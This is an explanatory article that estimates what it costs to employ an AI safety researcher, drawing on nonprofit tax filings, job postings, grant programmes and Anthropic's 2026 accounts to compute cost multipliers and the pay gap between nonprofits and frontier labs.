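# The cost of employing an AI safety researcher at nonprofits and frontier labs

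## What counts as the cost of a researcher

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They test models for dangerous abilities, try to work out what happens inside them, look for training methods that make them behave as intended, or study how governments might regulate them. Employing a researcher costs a good deal more than their salary. The extra cost depends on the employer and affects how many researchers a given sum of money can support.

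Some of these researchers work at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which rely mostly on grants and donations. Others work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These labs pay them from revenue and investors' money. Universities and government institutes also employ safety researchers, and funders pay some independent researchers directly.

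Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) dated its first work on AI safety to 2015 and named as its founding partner Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants, mostly to organisations, from the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many to individuals, from 2017 until its managers stepped back in 2026. EA Funds, which housed the fund, reports that it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000, and has opened a Transformative AI Fund to replace it.

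### One employee, several costs

Maya, an invented employee, does research full-time at an invented American nonprofit with a staff of 20. Her contract sets her gross salary at $200,000, which is her yearly cash pay before her own taxes, excluding stock and anything the employer pays on top. Employees tend to quote this figure, and the figures that follow are all larger.

Total compensation is salary, bonus, benefits and the value of stock granted for the year. Maya's employer has no stock to give and pays no bonuses, so hers is salary plus health insurance and pension contributions. (At a frontier lab stock can be a large part of pay.) Fully loaded cost is everything the employer spends to keep one person working for a year, including payroll taxes, benefits, office, support staff and compute, which means computing power, usually rented. For Maya the sum might run like this:

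| Item | Yearly cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Gross salary | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Health insurance and pension contributions | $36,000 | $236,000 (total compensation) |
| Employer's payroll taxes | $14,000 | $250,000 |
| Office and equipment | $40,000 | $290,000 |
| Compute | $70,000 | $360,000 |
| Support from outside firms, such as bookkeepers and lawyers | $40,000 | $400,000 (fully loaded cost) |

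The cost multiplier is fully loaded cost divided by gross salary, here $400,000 / $200,000 = 2.

These amounts are made up, but US health officials also use a multiplier of 2 when they lack better data. In *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025*, Kearsley (2025) tells analysts at the Department of Health and Human Services to value working time by starting with the pre-tax wage and adding taxes, benefits and overhead such as rent, utilities, office supplies and administration. Analysts without specific figures may assume that these additions equal the wage, so a lawyer's median wage of $72.15 an hour becomes a "fully loaded wage rate" of $144.29. This assumption is a convention that nobody derived from the accounts of research organisations. Kearsley's examples of overhead also leave out compute, so the multiplier could be well above 2 for a team that trains its own models, and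 might be well below 2 for two theorists who need only laptops and a whiteboard.

Benefits and payroll taxes add about 31% to the yearly salary of an average full-time private-sector worker in the US. *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) puts these workers' hourly wages at $36.97 and their benefits at $17.03. The benefits include $4.40 of paid leave, which a yearly salary already covers. Counting the leave as salary gives $41.37 in salary and $12.63 in other benefits, including payroll taxes. The same report puts benefits at 30.0% of what private employers spent on compensation in June 2026. That figure is a share of total compensation, equivalent to a 43% markup on wages, so its closeness to 31% is a coincidence. Maya's benefits and payroll taxes add 25%, which is plausible for someone paid well above the average wage, since health insurance costs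 an employer roughly the same whatever the salary. None of these percentages includes office space, bookkeeping or compute.

So far we have assumed that Maya works full-time. Many people in research don't, so estimates of staff numbers use the full-time equivalent, or FTE. One FTE is one person working full-time, or several part-time people whose hours add up to one full-time job. An adviser who comes in one day a week is 0.2 FTE. A professor who spends half the year on AI safety is 0.5 FTE, though a headcount would count them as one researcher.

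The last distinction is between average and marginal cost. If everyone at Maya's nonprofit costs what she does, the organisation spends $8 million a year on 20 people, an average of $400,000. Marginal cost is the cost of adding one more researcher. If the nonprofit has an empty desk and its bookkeeper charges the same for 21 staff as for 20, the new hire costs $330,000: $250,000 in pay, benefits and payroll taxes, $70,000 in compute and perhaps $10,000 for a laptop and other small expenses. If it has to rent another floor at $300,000 a year, the same hire costs $630,000, and the next several cost less because they can use that floor. Marginal cost can therefore be below or above the average, and it varies more from one hire to the next.

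### From money to researchers

A headcount conversion divides a sum of money by a cost per person to get a number of researchers, or multiplies to go the other way. Written out in full:

**researchers = F × s × r / (w × m)**

F is yearly funding, s is the share of that funding that reaches organisations employing researchers, w is the average gross salary of those organisations' staff, m is the cost multiplier, and r is the share of those staff who are researchers.

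Suppose funders give $10 million in a year and 80% of it, or $8 million, reaches such organisations. If the average salary is $200,000 and the multiplier is 2, each employee costs $400,000, so the $8 million pays for 20 people. If 60% of them are researchers, it pays for 12 researchers.

Dividing the $10 million by the salary alone would give 50 researchers. Subtracting the money that goes elsewhere reduces this to 40, applying the multiplier halves it to 20, and excluding staff who do no research leaves 12. Dividing by salary alone therefore overstates the number of researchers by a factor of m / (s × r), which here is a little over 4.

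Even the full formula compounds modest errors in its inputs, because it multiplies them together. If s and r are each 10% too high and w and m are each 10% too low, the estimate rises from 12 researchers to almost 18. If all four errors are reversed, it falls to 8. An estimate of this kind should therefore be given as a range, probably a wide one.

F is money per year, so a $10 million grant meant to last two years pays for 6 researchers at a time. F should include only money for AI safety, but the big funders also support other causes. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) puts AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants at about $29 million out of $34.33 million.

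The share s falls below 1 because funders also pay for courses, conferences, scholarships and campaigns, and because intermediaries can take a cut. Intermediaries create a second hazard, double counting. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the announcement that ended the Long-Term Future Fund, assigns about $0.9 million of the remaining balance to the Transformative AI Fund and about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders give jointly. Anyone who adds up the yearly totals of all three will count some of the same dollars twice. (Lightcone Commons waived its usual fees on this money, 3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators.)

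The salary w has to be the average over all staff. If the 12 researchers earn $230,000 each and their 8 colleagues earn $155,000, the average is still $200,000 and the answer is still 12. Using $230,000 from a job posting for researchers, without changing the other terms, would give about 10.

The worst mistake is to count the cost of support staff in both m and r. In the example, one method counts each of the 8 people who do no research as a member of staff with a separate cost, then uses r to remove them from the total. The other method spreads their whole cost across the researchers. Dividing $8 million by 12 gives about $667,000 per researcher, a multiplier of 3.3 on the average salary, and r drops out of the formula. Both methods give 12 researchers, but combining a multiplier of 3.3 with r = 0.6 gives about 7, because it adjusts for support staff twice.

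The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international handbook for research statistics, separates researchers from technicians and other supporting staff. Eurostat (2026), which follows the manual, defines researchers as professionals who create new knowledge, products or methods, or who manage the projects concerned. It counts technicians, administrators and clerks who directly serve a project as other research personnel. It excludes canteen, maintenance and security staff from personnel but includes their wages in the cost of the research. Under Eurostat's definitions, technicians would be counted in r and security guards in m. A different division would work as well, provided both numbers use the same one.

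Who counts as a researcher is partly a matter of taste. A research engineer who builds software for other people's experiments could be counted or left out, and at a small organisation that choice can change r by several points.

### Which cost for which question

A donor deciding whether to give to an existing nonprofit wants the marginal cost, since the donation adds to an existing budget. A $2 million donation to Maya's employer would fund 3 more researchers at the average cost of $667,000 each, or 6 at the marginal cost of $330,000, which takes the empty desks into account. The actual number is probably in between, because a team that grows from 12 researchers to 18 will eventually need another person in operations. Only the nonprofit knows how much spare capacity it has, so the donor should ask. If the nonprofit would close without the donation, the average cost is the better guide,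 because the donation also preserves the existing jobs.

For a donor who supports an individual directly, the cost is the grant. But a $100,000 grant is worth less to the recipient than a $100,000 salary, because the recipient has to use it to cover expenses that an employer would normally pay on top of salary. These include health insurance, a desk, any compute and, in the US, the employer's half of payroll taxes, which self-employed people owe themselves.

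A founder writing a budget needs the fully loaded cost, built up item by item from real quotes, as in Maya's table. A multiplier is mainly useful as a check. If the items add up to only 1.2 times salaries, the founder has probably forgotten something. Early hires tend to cost more than the average at an established organisation because the costs of accounts, insurance and legal advice are divided among only two or three people.

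These sums are large compared with the grants on offer to beginners. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page gives a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000, and at $400,000 a year the top of that range would pay for four and a half months of Maya's work. A founder also has to get by while waiting for larger sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its main grant rounds take six to eight months, although it can pay smaller "speculation grants" within about a month of approving them. It accepts applications from individuals only if they have a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the money on their behalf. Sponsors commonly charge a fee, which the founder also has to budget for.

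Someone estimating the size of the field should use every term in the formula, and the average fully loaded cost rather than the marginal cost, because the estimate has to cover leases and bookkeepers as well as the latest hire. Rearranging the formula gives the funding behind a known number of researchers: F = researchers × w × m / (s × r). For the 12 researchers, this gives the original $10 million. For a safety team at a frontier lab, s drops out because no grant passes through a funder on its way to the team, and the result is an estimate of what the company spends.

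## Estimating the cost at a nonprofit

An outsider can estimate the cost of a nonprofit researcher by finding a salary, applying a cost multiplier, and checking the result against an organisation's whole budget. Most of the evidence comes from Form 990, the public tax return that all but the smallest US nonprofits file each year.

### Step 1: find a salary

Form 990 includes a table of named people and their pay. The instructions printed on MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) require a nonprofit to list its officers, directors and trustees whatever their pay, its key employees, and the five best-paid other employees who received more than $100,000. Everyone else appears only in totals. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an AI safety nonprofit that dates from 2000. It had 28 employees in 2024, and 15 people received more than $100,000, but the table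 gives salaries for only 11. Their median was about $220,000. Spread over all 28 employees, MIRI's wage bill averages $154,000. (The full-time average is probably higher, since the 28 include anyone who joined or left during the year.)

Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, used these tables to survey pay across the field while his employer, MATS, was reviewing its own salaries. MATS pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors. Kidd collected the listed pay at many AI safety and effective altruism organisations for 2019 to 2023 from Nonprofit Explorer, the news organisation ProPublica's database of filings. He left out OpenAI's nonprofit, whose best-paid people work for the company, but included Open Philanthropy's nonprofit staff, although the best-paid people there probably worked for a separate company too. The most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000.

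That figure is a mode, and a few high earners pull the average for the people listed above it. It is probably higher than the average for all staff, which is the figure required for a headcount conversion. Kidd thought that leaving out people paid less than $100,000 made little difference to the medians. But the five-person limit also excludes some people paid more than $100,000, including at least four at MIRI. People paid less than that can also be most of the staff. At FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that started in 2022, only 6 of the 22 employees received more than $100,000 in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that reproduces filings line by line.

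Similar organisations also pay very differently. According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, Redwood paid its chief executive $272,000 and one member of technical staff $315,000 in 2023. Lucidodata's *FAR AI INC* lists $144,000 for FAR.AI's chief executive that year and about $116,000 for a researcher. Kidd, who used this pair as an example, guessed that the gap mainly reflected differences in funding and perhaps inconsistent pay policies. Policy looks like the better explanation, because the two had similar revenues in 2023, $10.0 million and $8.1 million. In its 2024 filing, also reproduced by Siviq, Redwood reported comparing its salaries with those of machine learning engineers in the Bay Area and with offers its staff had received elsewhere. FAR.AI compared itself with nonprofits of similar size, field and location.

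Even a named person's pay is easy to misread if it covers only part of a year. One Redwood researcher earned $385,000 in 2022 and $179,000 in 2023. The second figure is almost exactly Kidd's mode, but it covers only the six months before the researcher left. Three more of Redwood's listed technical staff left during 2023, and partial-year pay lowers the year's figures unless the estimate corrects for it.

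Pay can also be reported outside the salary column. METR, which measures what AI systems can do autonomously, listed six technical staff in 2024 with median pay of $200,000. Two of them were also paid by a related organisation, and including that pay raises the median to $227,000, according to figures in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. MIRI lists its chief financial officer with a salary of zero and $117,000 in "other compensation".

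The pay lists also include people who do no research, so finding researchers' pay requires checking job titles. Of the six employees on FAR.AI's list, two ran the organisation, one ran its coworking space and one directed a project that FAR.AI hosted. The other two were researchers, who earned about $135,000 each, below the list's median of about $154,000. Lucidodata's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists two machine learning engineers, at $151,000 and $182,000, alongside two co-directors of MATS, a separate programme. At the Center for AI Safety, the three research engineers in the 2024 filing received $144,000, $153,000 and $192,000, while the executive director received $321,000, according to Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc*.

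Filings also appear long after the year they cover. MIRI signed its 2024 return in November 2025, and in August 2026 the newest return on FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* was still for 2024. Pay can change a lot in that time. FAR.AI's chief executive's pay rose from $144,000 in 2023 to $229,000 in 2024, and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows MIRI's rising from $150,000 to $242,000 over the same period.

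Job postings avoid this lag. METR's *Member of Technical Staff Research*, which a job board's copy dates to March 2026, offered research staff a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and more for exceptional candidates. An earlier METR posting for research engineers offered $180,000 to $420,000. The bottom of the range is $70,000 higher in the newer posting, though the two roles differ. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs".

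FAR.AI advertises much less: $100,000 to $190,000 for a *Research Engineer*, $120,000 to $190,000 for a *Research Scientist*, $150,000 to $250,000 for a *Senior Research Engineer*, and $170,000 to $270,000 for a *Research Lead*, who leads a team. Redwood Research's careers page doesn't give pay for its open roles, so its 2024 filing, which lists $315,000 for the chief scientist, is still the best guide.

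A job posting is more current than a filing, but it gives a pay range, and outsiders don't know where in that range employees' salaries fall. The top of METR's range is 1.8 times the bottom.

Neither source covers the whole world. Researchers employed by British or Canadian charities don't appear in any Form 990. Researchers who work abroad for an American nonprofit through an intermediary, which is how FAR.AI employs its staff outside the US, usually don't either.

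### Step 2: apply a multiplier

The cost of employing a researcher is usually estimated at twice their gross salary. This multiplier comes from Stephen McAleese, who needed a cost per researcher to estimate what AI companies spend on safety. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30% to gross salary, and office space, travel, events and compute add more. To estimate the full cost, McAleese divided total expenses by wages in two nonprofits' tax returns. The ratio was 1.6 at MIRI and 3.3 at Redwood, and from these McAleese settled on "about twice" gross salary as a rule of thumb.

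Applied to Kidd's $178,000, a multiplier of 1.6 gives about $285,000, 2 gives $356,000 and 3.3 gives $587,000. The choice of multiplier therefore matters more than most disagreements about salary, and a sample of two is thin support for it. The filings for 2024 give four more ratios:

| Organisation | Total expenses | Wages | Expenses / wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6.51 million | $4.31 million | 1.5 |
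| METR | $8.23 million | $4.08 million | 2.0 |
| Redwood | $2.92 million | $0.74 million | 3.9 |
| FAR.AI | $8.60 million | $2.01 million | 4.3 |

METR's ratio matches the rule of thumb, and MIRI's is close to MIRI's old figure, having stayed between 1.5 and 1.9 since 2018. The other two ratios are high enough to be worth breaking down.

Redwood's expenses include $680,000 that it gave to Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that it used to run and that had become a separate organisation. Without that transfer, the ratio is 3.0. Redwood also paid a research manager $105,000 as a contractor, and counting this as wages lowers the ratio to 2.6. Another $623,000 went to three suppliers of compute and access to AI models, and excluding that too lowers the ratio to 1.9. The multiplier should include compute, which is a cost of Redwood's research, but not the Constellation transfer. McAleese's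 3.3 probably also includes spending on Constellation, since Redwood was still running it before 2024.

FAR.AI gave $1.46 million in grants to other researchers, and without these its ratio is 3.6. It also spent $1.14 million on a coworking space for 40 to 50 members, many of whom work for other employers. Its own research programmes cost $2.96 million, about a third of the total. But its spending on information technology, which would normally include compute, almost equalled its wages. The pay of staff abroad is probably counted as fees for services, which raises expenses without raising wages.

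Low pay also raises the ratio. FAR.AI spends about $91,000 per employee on wages, compared with $154,000 at MIRI. If FAR.AI had paid MIRI's average and changed nothing else, its ratio without grants would have been 2.5 instead of 3.6. A high multiplier can therefore reflect either high research costs or low salaries, and applying FAR.AI's multiplier to a METR salary would give an estimate that is much too high.

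The same problem appears when salaries rise. At a multiplier of 2, a METR researcher paid $227,000 has another $227,000 in overhead. Suppose METR now hires someone at $350,000, the middle of its 2026 range. Doubling gives $700,000, but a better-paid researcher doesn't need more office space and may not need more compute. Adding the old $227,000 to the new salary gives $577,000, plus a little for payroll taxes and pension contributions. The actual cost depends on how METR's overhead has grown since 2024, but for high salaries it is safer to add overhead as a dollar amount than to use a multiplier.

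McAleese's 30% for benefits and payroll taxes looks too high for these employers. In the 2024 filings, those expenses come to only 13% or 14% of wages at MIRI, Redwood and FAR.AI. The wage figures include some of the leaders' benefits, but counting those as benefits instead raises the share only to 14% at FAR.AI and 16% at Redwood. The 30% is about right for the average private employer in the US, but health insurance is a smaller share of higher salaries. Using a lower percentage would make little difference to the rule of thumb, which is based on the ratios of total expenses to wages.

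### Step 3: divide the budget by the staff

The check is to divide an organisation's yearly expenses, minus any money it passed on to others, by its number of employees. For 2024 this gives about $222,000 at MIRI, $325,000 at FAR.AI and $374,000 at Redwood, compared with the $356,000 from multiplying Kidd's salary by McAleese's multiplier.

This check is only useful if the salary and multiplier come from outside the filing. If the salary is the filing's average wage and the multiplier is its ratio of total budget to total wages, their product is always the budget divided by the number of staff, so the check can't fail.

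The general estimate is 60% too high for MIRI. MIRI's staff worked on policy research and public communication in 2024, which need little compute, so a multiplier of 2 was too high. The estimate is within 10% for FAR.AI, but only because two errors nearly cancel. Kidd's salary figure is almost double FAR.AI's average wage, and McAleese's multiplier is little more than half FAR.AI's actual ratio.

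Redwood's estimate of $374,000 per person is uncertain because its staff is so small that counting two or three people differently changes the result substantially. Its filing counts six employees, but the pay of the three it names accounts for all the wages. Either the other three worked very little, or Redwood recorded their pay under another heading. If we count only the three named employees and the contractor, and treat the one who left in July as seven-twelfths of a person, the estimate rises to about $626,000 each.

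At larger organisations, the employee count on Form 990 can be too high or too low. It includes everyone employed at any time in the year, so someone who stayed for three months counts as much as someone who stayed for twelve. This makes the cost per FTE look too low. The count also leaves out contractors and staff abroad, whose pay is still in the expenses, which makes the cost per FTE look too high.

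The result is also a cost per employee, and only some employees are researchers. FAR.AI's undated job posting *Head of Engineering (Research)* mentions 15 technical staff and a plan to reach 30. If FAR.AI already had those 15 in 2024, it spent about $476,000 per technical employee, compared with $325,000 per employee overall. Either figure can be used as long as the conversion treats support staff the same way.

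### Researchers paid by individual grants

Researchers without an employer look far cheaper. In a late 2024 appeal to donors, the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed, estimated that $1 million paid for roughly 10 person-years of work, at typical stipends of about $100,000. The same money would pay for fewer than three nonprofit employees for a year at $356,000 each.

A $100,000 stipend is $78,000 less than Kidd's $178,000 salary, which explains only part of the $256,000 difference between the two figures. The other $178,000 is overhead, which the grant doesn't cover separately. A person working alone doesn't need some of it, such as managers or a human resources department. The researcher pays for the rest out of the stipend or goes without.

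The 10 person-years also mix two kinds of recipient. The fund imagined spending roughly half of the $1 million on 5 to 10 people who were training or changing careers, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. The other half would support 2 to 5 full-time independent researchers, which works out at $100,000 to $250,000 each. The upper end of that range is above Kidd's figure for salaried staff. A donor who wants experienced researchers can therefore expect well under 10 person-years per $1 million.

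Other organizations also pay part of the cost. More than two-thirds of the participants in a typical MATS cohort applied to the fund for money, and by then MATS had already paid for their training and mentoring. The $100,000 doesn't include the hours the fund's part-time grantmakers spent reading applications, or a large compute bill. Redwood spent $623,000 on compute and model access in 2024, which would have covered six of these stipends, so the cheap person-years suit theory, writing and small experiments better than work that needs a cluster of GPUs.

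## Estimating the cost at a frontier lab, and the pay gap

Frontier labs don't file Form 990, so outsiders have to rely on job postings, pay estimates and, for Anthropic, the accounts it published before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Yearly pay for a lab employee in these sources ranges from about $300,000 to well over $1 million, mostly because some include stock and others don't.

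### Advertised salaries

OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, an undated posting for a job in San Francisco, lists a pay range of $295,000 to $445,000. The midpoint is $370,000. The $445,000 sometimes reported as a safety researcher's pay at OpenAI is the top of this range. The job is on the Preparedness team, which monitors what OpenAI's models can do and builds safeguards against the most serious risks.

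OpenAI offers equity on top of this but doesn't say how much, so the range covers gross salary only. The salary is for an experienced researcher, as the posting describes a suitable candidate as having at least two years' experience in AI safety and four in research engineering. As with METR's postings, outsiders can't tell where in the range most of the team's salaries fall.

### Estimates that include stock

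*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, covers a much wider range of people, from postdocs on about $50,000 a year to a few stars on more than $30 million. Ordinary researchers at frontier labs fall in between, at around $1 million. Epoch AI calls these ballpark figures, and their quality varies. The postdoc figure comes from US National Science Foundation data, and the professor figure from a 2024 survey of computer science departments. For ordinary lab researchers, Epoch AI used pay at two OpenAI grades, L4 and L5, on Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. The figure for the stars comes from news reports.

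The $1 million figure is the more useful one here, though it comes from people at one company who chose to report their pay, and it isn't specific to safety. The $30 million figure is a poor guide to typical pay because journalists report startling packages, and a package's headline value usually covers several years and depends on the person staying. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher who joined Meta on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year.

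Epoch AI explains the spread with the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect". Small differences in ability can produce huge differences in pay if one person's work reaches a very large market and several slightly weaker people can't replace that person. Both conditions seem to hold at frontier labs. An improvement to a model reaches every user, and a lab has enough compute for only a limited number of experiments, so it wants people who choose them well. The effect is probably weaker for safety researchers, because their work reaches the same users but adds less directly to revenue. Star pay also reflects factors such as managing a team or knowing the results of experiments that rivals haven't run.

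### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. From the updated version, Kabir reports $1.7 billion in employee compensation for the quarter, or $106,920 per employee per month, which is about $1.28 million a year. These figures imply about 5,300 employees, which matches the September 30 headcount in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

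This calculation divides pay for the whole quarter by the number of employees on the last day, but Anthropic was growing fast. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. If that number grew by a steady percentage each month, the average for the third quarter was about 4,700, and compensation per employee was closer to $1.45 million a year.

Both figures are averages across everyone at the company, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and a safety researcher probably earns more than the average. EconoTimes reports one total for personnel and another for compute and infrastructure, but doesn't break down personnel costs by department, so average pay for researchers can't be calculated from its report. Epoch AI's figure of $1 million for ordinary OpenAI researchers is of the same order of magnitude as the company-wide averages.

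Most of the $1.28 million is stock, and the published figures allow a rough split. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which leaves out stock pay and the cost of matching employees' donations to charity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the other amounts needed:

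- The adjusted profit is 15% of $16.96 billion in revenue, or about $2.54 billion.
- Anthropic actually made an operating loss of $567 million, so the adjustment added back about $3.11 billion.
- The donation match accounts for $2.0 billion of this, which leaves about $1.1 billion of stock pay.

Stock is therefore about two-thirds of the $1.7 billion. Per employee, that is about $840,000 a year in stock and $440,000 in cash pay, benefits and payroll taxes. Subtracting a plausible amount for benefits and taxes leaves a salary of $350,000 to $390,000, close to the midpoint of OpenAI's range. This agreement supports the estimate only weakly, because rounding in the published figures could change the $440,000 by $100,000 or more.

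The stock figure is also an accounting expense, which can be very different from what employees receive. A company normally values stock on the grant date and spreads that value over the years the employee has to stay to earn it. If an employee is granted $400,000 of stock to be earned over four years, the company records $100,000 a year. If the share price rises tenfold soon after the grant, the employee receives stock worth $1 million a year, but the company still records $100,000.

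Anthropic's staff have had gains on something like this scale. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, shows the company's valuation rising almost sixteenfold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. The price of each share rose by less, because Anthropic issued new shares during that time. Staff could turn some of their gains into cash before the listing, because in February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion.

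Stock expense can also appear in the accounts late. Many private companies grant restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, on the condition that the employee stays long enough and the company lists or is sold. Under accounting rules, companies don't record the expense of such grants until the listing, when several years' worth can appear at once. Anthropic was already recording at least some of its stock expense. EconoTimes reports that stock pay in the first half of 2026 was $1.9 billion higher than a year earlier, while cash pay rose by $510 million. But if some grants did depend on the listing, the third-quarter figure is too low, and pay will appear to jump in the fourth quarter.

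Two other items in the coverage are easy to misread. The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026) covers options and restricted stock units granted through the Dublin operation, but the total doesn't give pay per person without the number of people who shared it. The Class E shares that Anthropic planned to issue to employees at the listing carry limited voting rights and no claim on the company's money, so they add nothing to pay.

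### From pay to fully loaded cost

Dividing total expenses by wages gives a usable cost multiplier for a nonprofit, but not for Anthropic. Nolan puts Anthropic's operating expenses for the third quarter at $17.5 billion, about 10 times employee compensation. Applying that multiplier to $1.28 million would put the cost of one employee at $13 million a year, but much of the spending is on computers that serve customers, which the company would need even if it employed no safety researchers.

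Doubling pay gives a poor estimate of the cost at a lab, as it does for high nonprofit salaries, so it makes more sense to start with total compensation and add other costs as dollar amounts.

Compute is the hardest cost to estimate. Sacra reports $9.86 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter, or about $7.4 million per employee per year. A safety researcher who used a tenth of that average would add $740,000 a year to the cost of employing them, while someone writing policy would add almost nothing. A reasonable estimate for a technical safety researcher at Anthropic is therefore $1.3 million to $1.5 million a year before compute, and perhaps $2 million or more with it. The higher figure depends on a guess about how much compute the researcher uses.

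Anthropic's donation match cost $2.0 billion in the third quarter, more than all employee compensation. The match is arguably a benefit of working there, and so part of fully loaded cost. But it is better to report it separately, because the charge depends on when employees donate and what their shares are worth. Multiplying one quarter's charge by four would give an unreliable annual figure.

### The size of the gap

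A fair comparison uses the same measure, either salary or total pay, for similar jobs at about the same time. OpenAI's posting is for experienced candidates, so the closest match at FAR.AI is its senior research engineer, at $150,000 to $250,000. METR's 2026 range for research staff is $250,000 to $450,000. The table uses the middle of each range. Anthropic's figure probably includes benefits and payroll taxes, so for total pay the table adds 14% to the nonprofit salaries to cover both, an estimate based on several nonprofits' tax filings.

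| Comparison | Lab | Nonprofit | Lab / nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary: OpenAI and METR | $370,000 | $350,000 | 1.1 |
| Salary: OpenAI and FAR.AI | $370,000 | $200,000 | 1.9 |
| Total pay: Anthropic and METR | $1.28 million | $399,000 | 3.2 |
| Total pay: Anthropic and FAR.AI | $1.28 million | $228,000 | 5.6 |
| Mixed: Anthropic's total pay in 2026 and Kidd's salary for 2023 | $1.28 million | $178,000 | 7.2 |

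METR nearly matches OpenAI on salary, and almost all of the gap between METR and the labs comes from stock. FAR.AI is well behind on both. The total-pay rows compare all of Anthropic's staff with researchers at the nonprofits, so they probably understate the gap for researchers.

The last row shows a comparison to avoid, because it sets stock, benefits and salary in 2026 against salary alone three years earlier. Calling the result a salary gap would overstate that gap almost fourfold for FAR.AI and nearly sevenfold for METR. Mixing measures the other way can make METR appear to pay better than OpenAI, since OpenAI's $370,000 salary is less than METR's $399,000 in total pay.

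Pay has risen steeply at both METR and Anthropic, but the ratio between them seems to have changed little. In 2024, METR's technical staff had median pay of $227,000, or about $259,000 with benefits and payroll taxes. The growth rate that EconoTimes reports implies that Anthropic spent about $540 million on personnel in the first half of 2025. If its staff grew steadily, as assumed above, that is about $900,000 per employee per year, or 3.4 times METR's figure.

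### Should nonprofits pay more?

People who want higher nonprofit pay argue that low salaries cause the shortage of researchers that nonprofits complain about. A good candidate with an offer from a lab turns the nonprofit down, or accepts and leaves after two years. Low pay also favours people who have savings or no children to support, which has little to do with research ability. On this view, saving $100,000 on salary is not worth leaving a job empty for a year.

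The opposing worry is that higher salaries mostly go to people who would have done the work anyway. Maya's employer, an invented nonprofit, has 12 researchers and a budget of $8 million. Raising each researcher's salary by $100,000 costs $1.2 million a year, plus some payroll tax. That money would instead pay for about two more researchers at the nonprofit's average cost, or between three and four at its marginal cost. To be worth it, the raise has to attract or keep at least that many researchers, or noticeably better ones.

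Keeping pay fair among colleagues can make a hire much more expensive. If a candidate will only come for an extra $100,000 a year, paying it to that person alone raises the cost of the hire from about $330,000 to $430,000 a year. If the nonprofit also gives the other 12 employees the same raise, that one hire costs about $1.6 million a year. With four such hires, the colleagues' raises add $300,000 to the cost of each.

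Bidding wars are a problem for the field more than for any one employer. If Redwood outbids METR for a researcher, Redwood gains at METR's expense and donors pay more for the same work. If Redwood instead hires a physicist or software engineer who would otherwise have stayed out of AI safety, the field gains a person. Hiring from a lab's safety team falls between these cases, because the researcher was already working on safety but may be freer to criticise the lab from outside. A donor asked to pay for raises should therefore ask where a nonprofit's last few hires came from and which candidates turned it down.

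Nonprofits can't outbid the labs. Paying 12 researchers Anthropic's average would cost over $15 million, almost twice the whole budget of Maya's employer. But Epoch AI's argument about stars suggests that nonprofits may not need to match the labs' pay. If small differences in ability produce large differences in pay, a nonprofit that loses the most expensive candidate may find someone nearly as good for far less. However, Epoch AI also argues that several good researchers can't always replace an excellent one. That seems more likely to matter for a project that depends on a few difficult choices of experiment than for one that runs a large set of routine tests.

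Some people also complain that funders pay their own staff more than the researchers they support. A funder can set its own salaries, while a grantee has to justify every raise in an application, sometimes to the same funder. Higher pay in grantmaking can also draw experienced researchers out of research. The usual defence is that grantmakers' decisions affect a lot of money. If a grantmaker oversees $20 million a year, an extra $100,000 in salary is 0.5% of it, and slightly better choices would repay the cost. That may justify high pay for grantmakers, but it doesn't show that grantees should earn less. A fair comparison would match people by experience and city, since a funder's staff may be more senior.

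Anthropic's donation match may soon change this argument. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes the match as a sign that enormous sums are about to reach nonprofits. Even a small share of that money could pay for raises across AI safety. It could also lead more nonprofits to bid for the same researchers, which would increase salaries much faster than the number of researchers.

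### Pay that employees give up

Someone who leaves an average job at Anthropic for the middle of METR's range gives up about $880,000 a year before tax, and perhaps half of that after federal and California taxes. The employee bears this cost, not METR, so it doesn't belong in the fully loaded cost of a METR researcher or in a conversion of funding into headcount. A donor who included it would conclude that each METR researcher costs over $1 million, and would far underestimate how many researchers a donation could fund.

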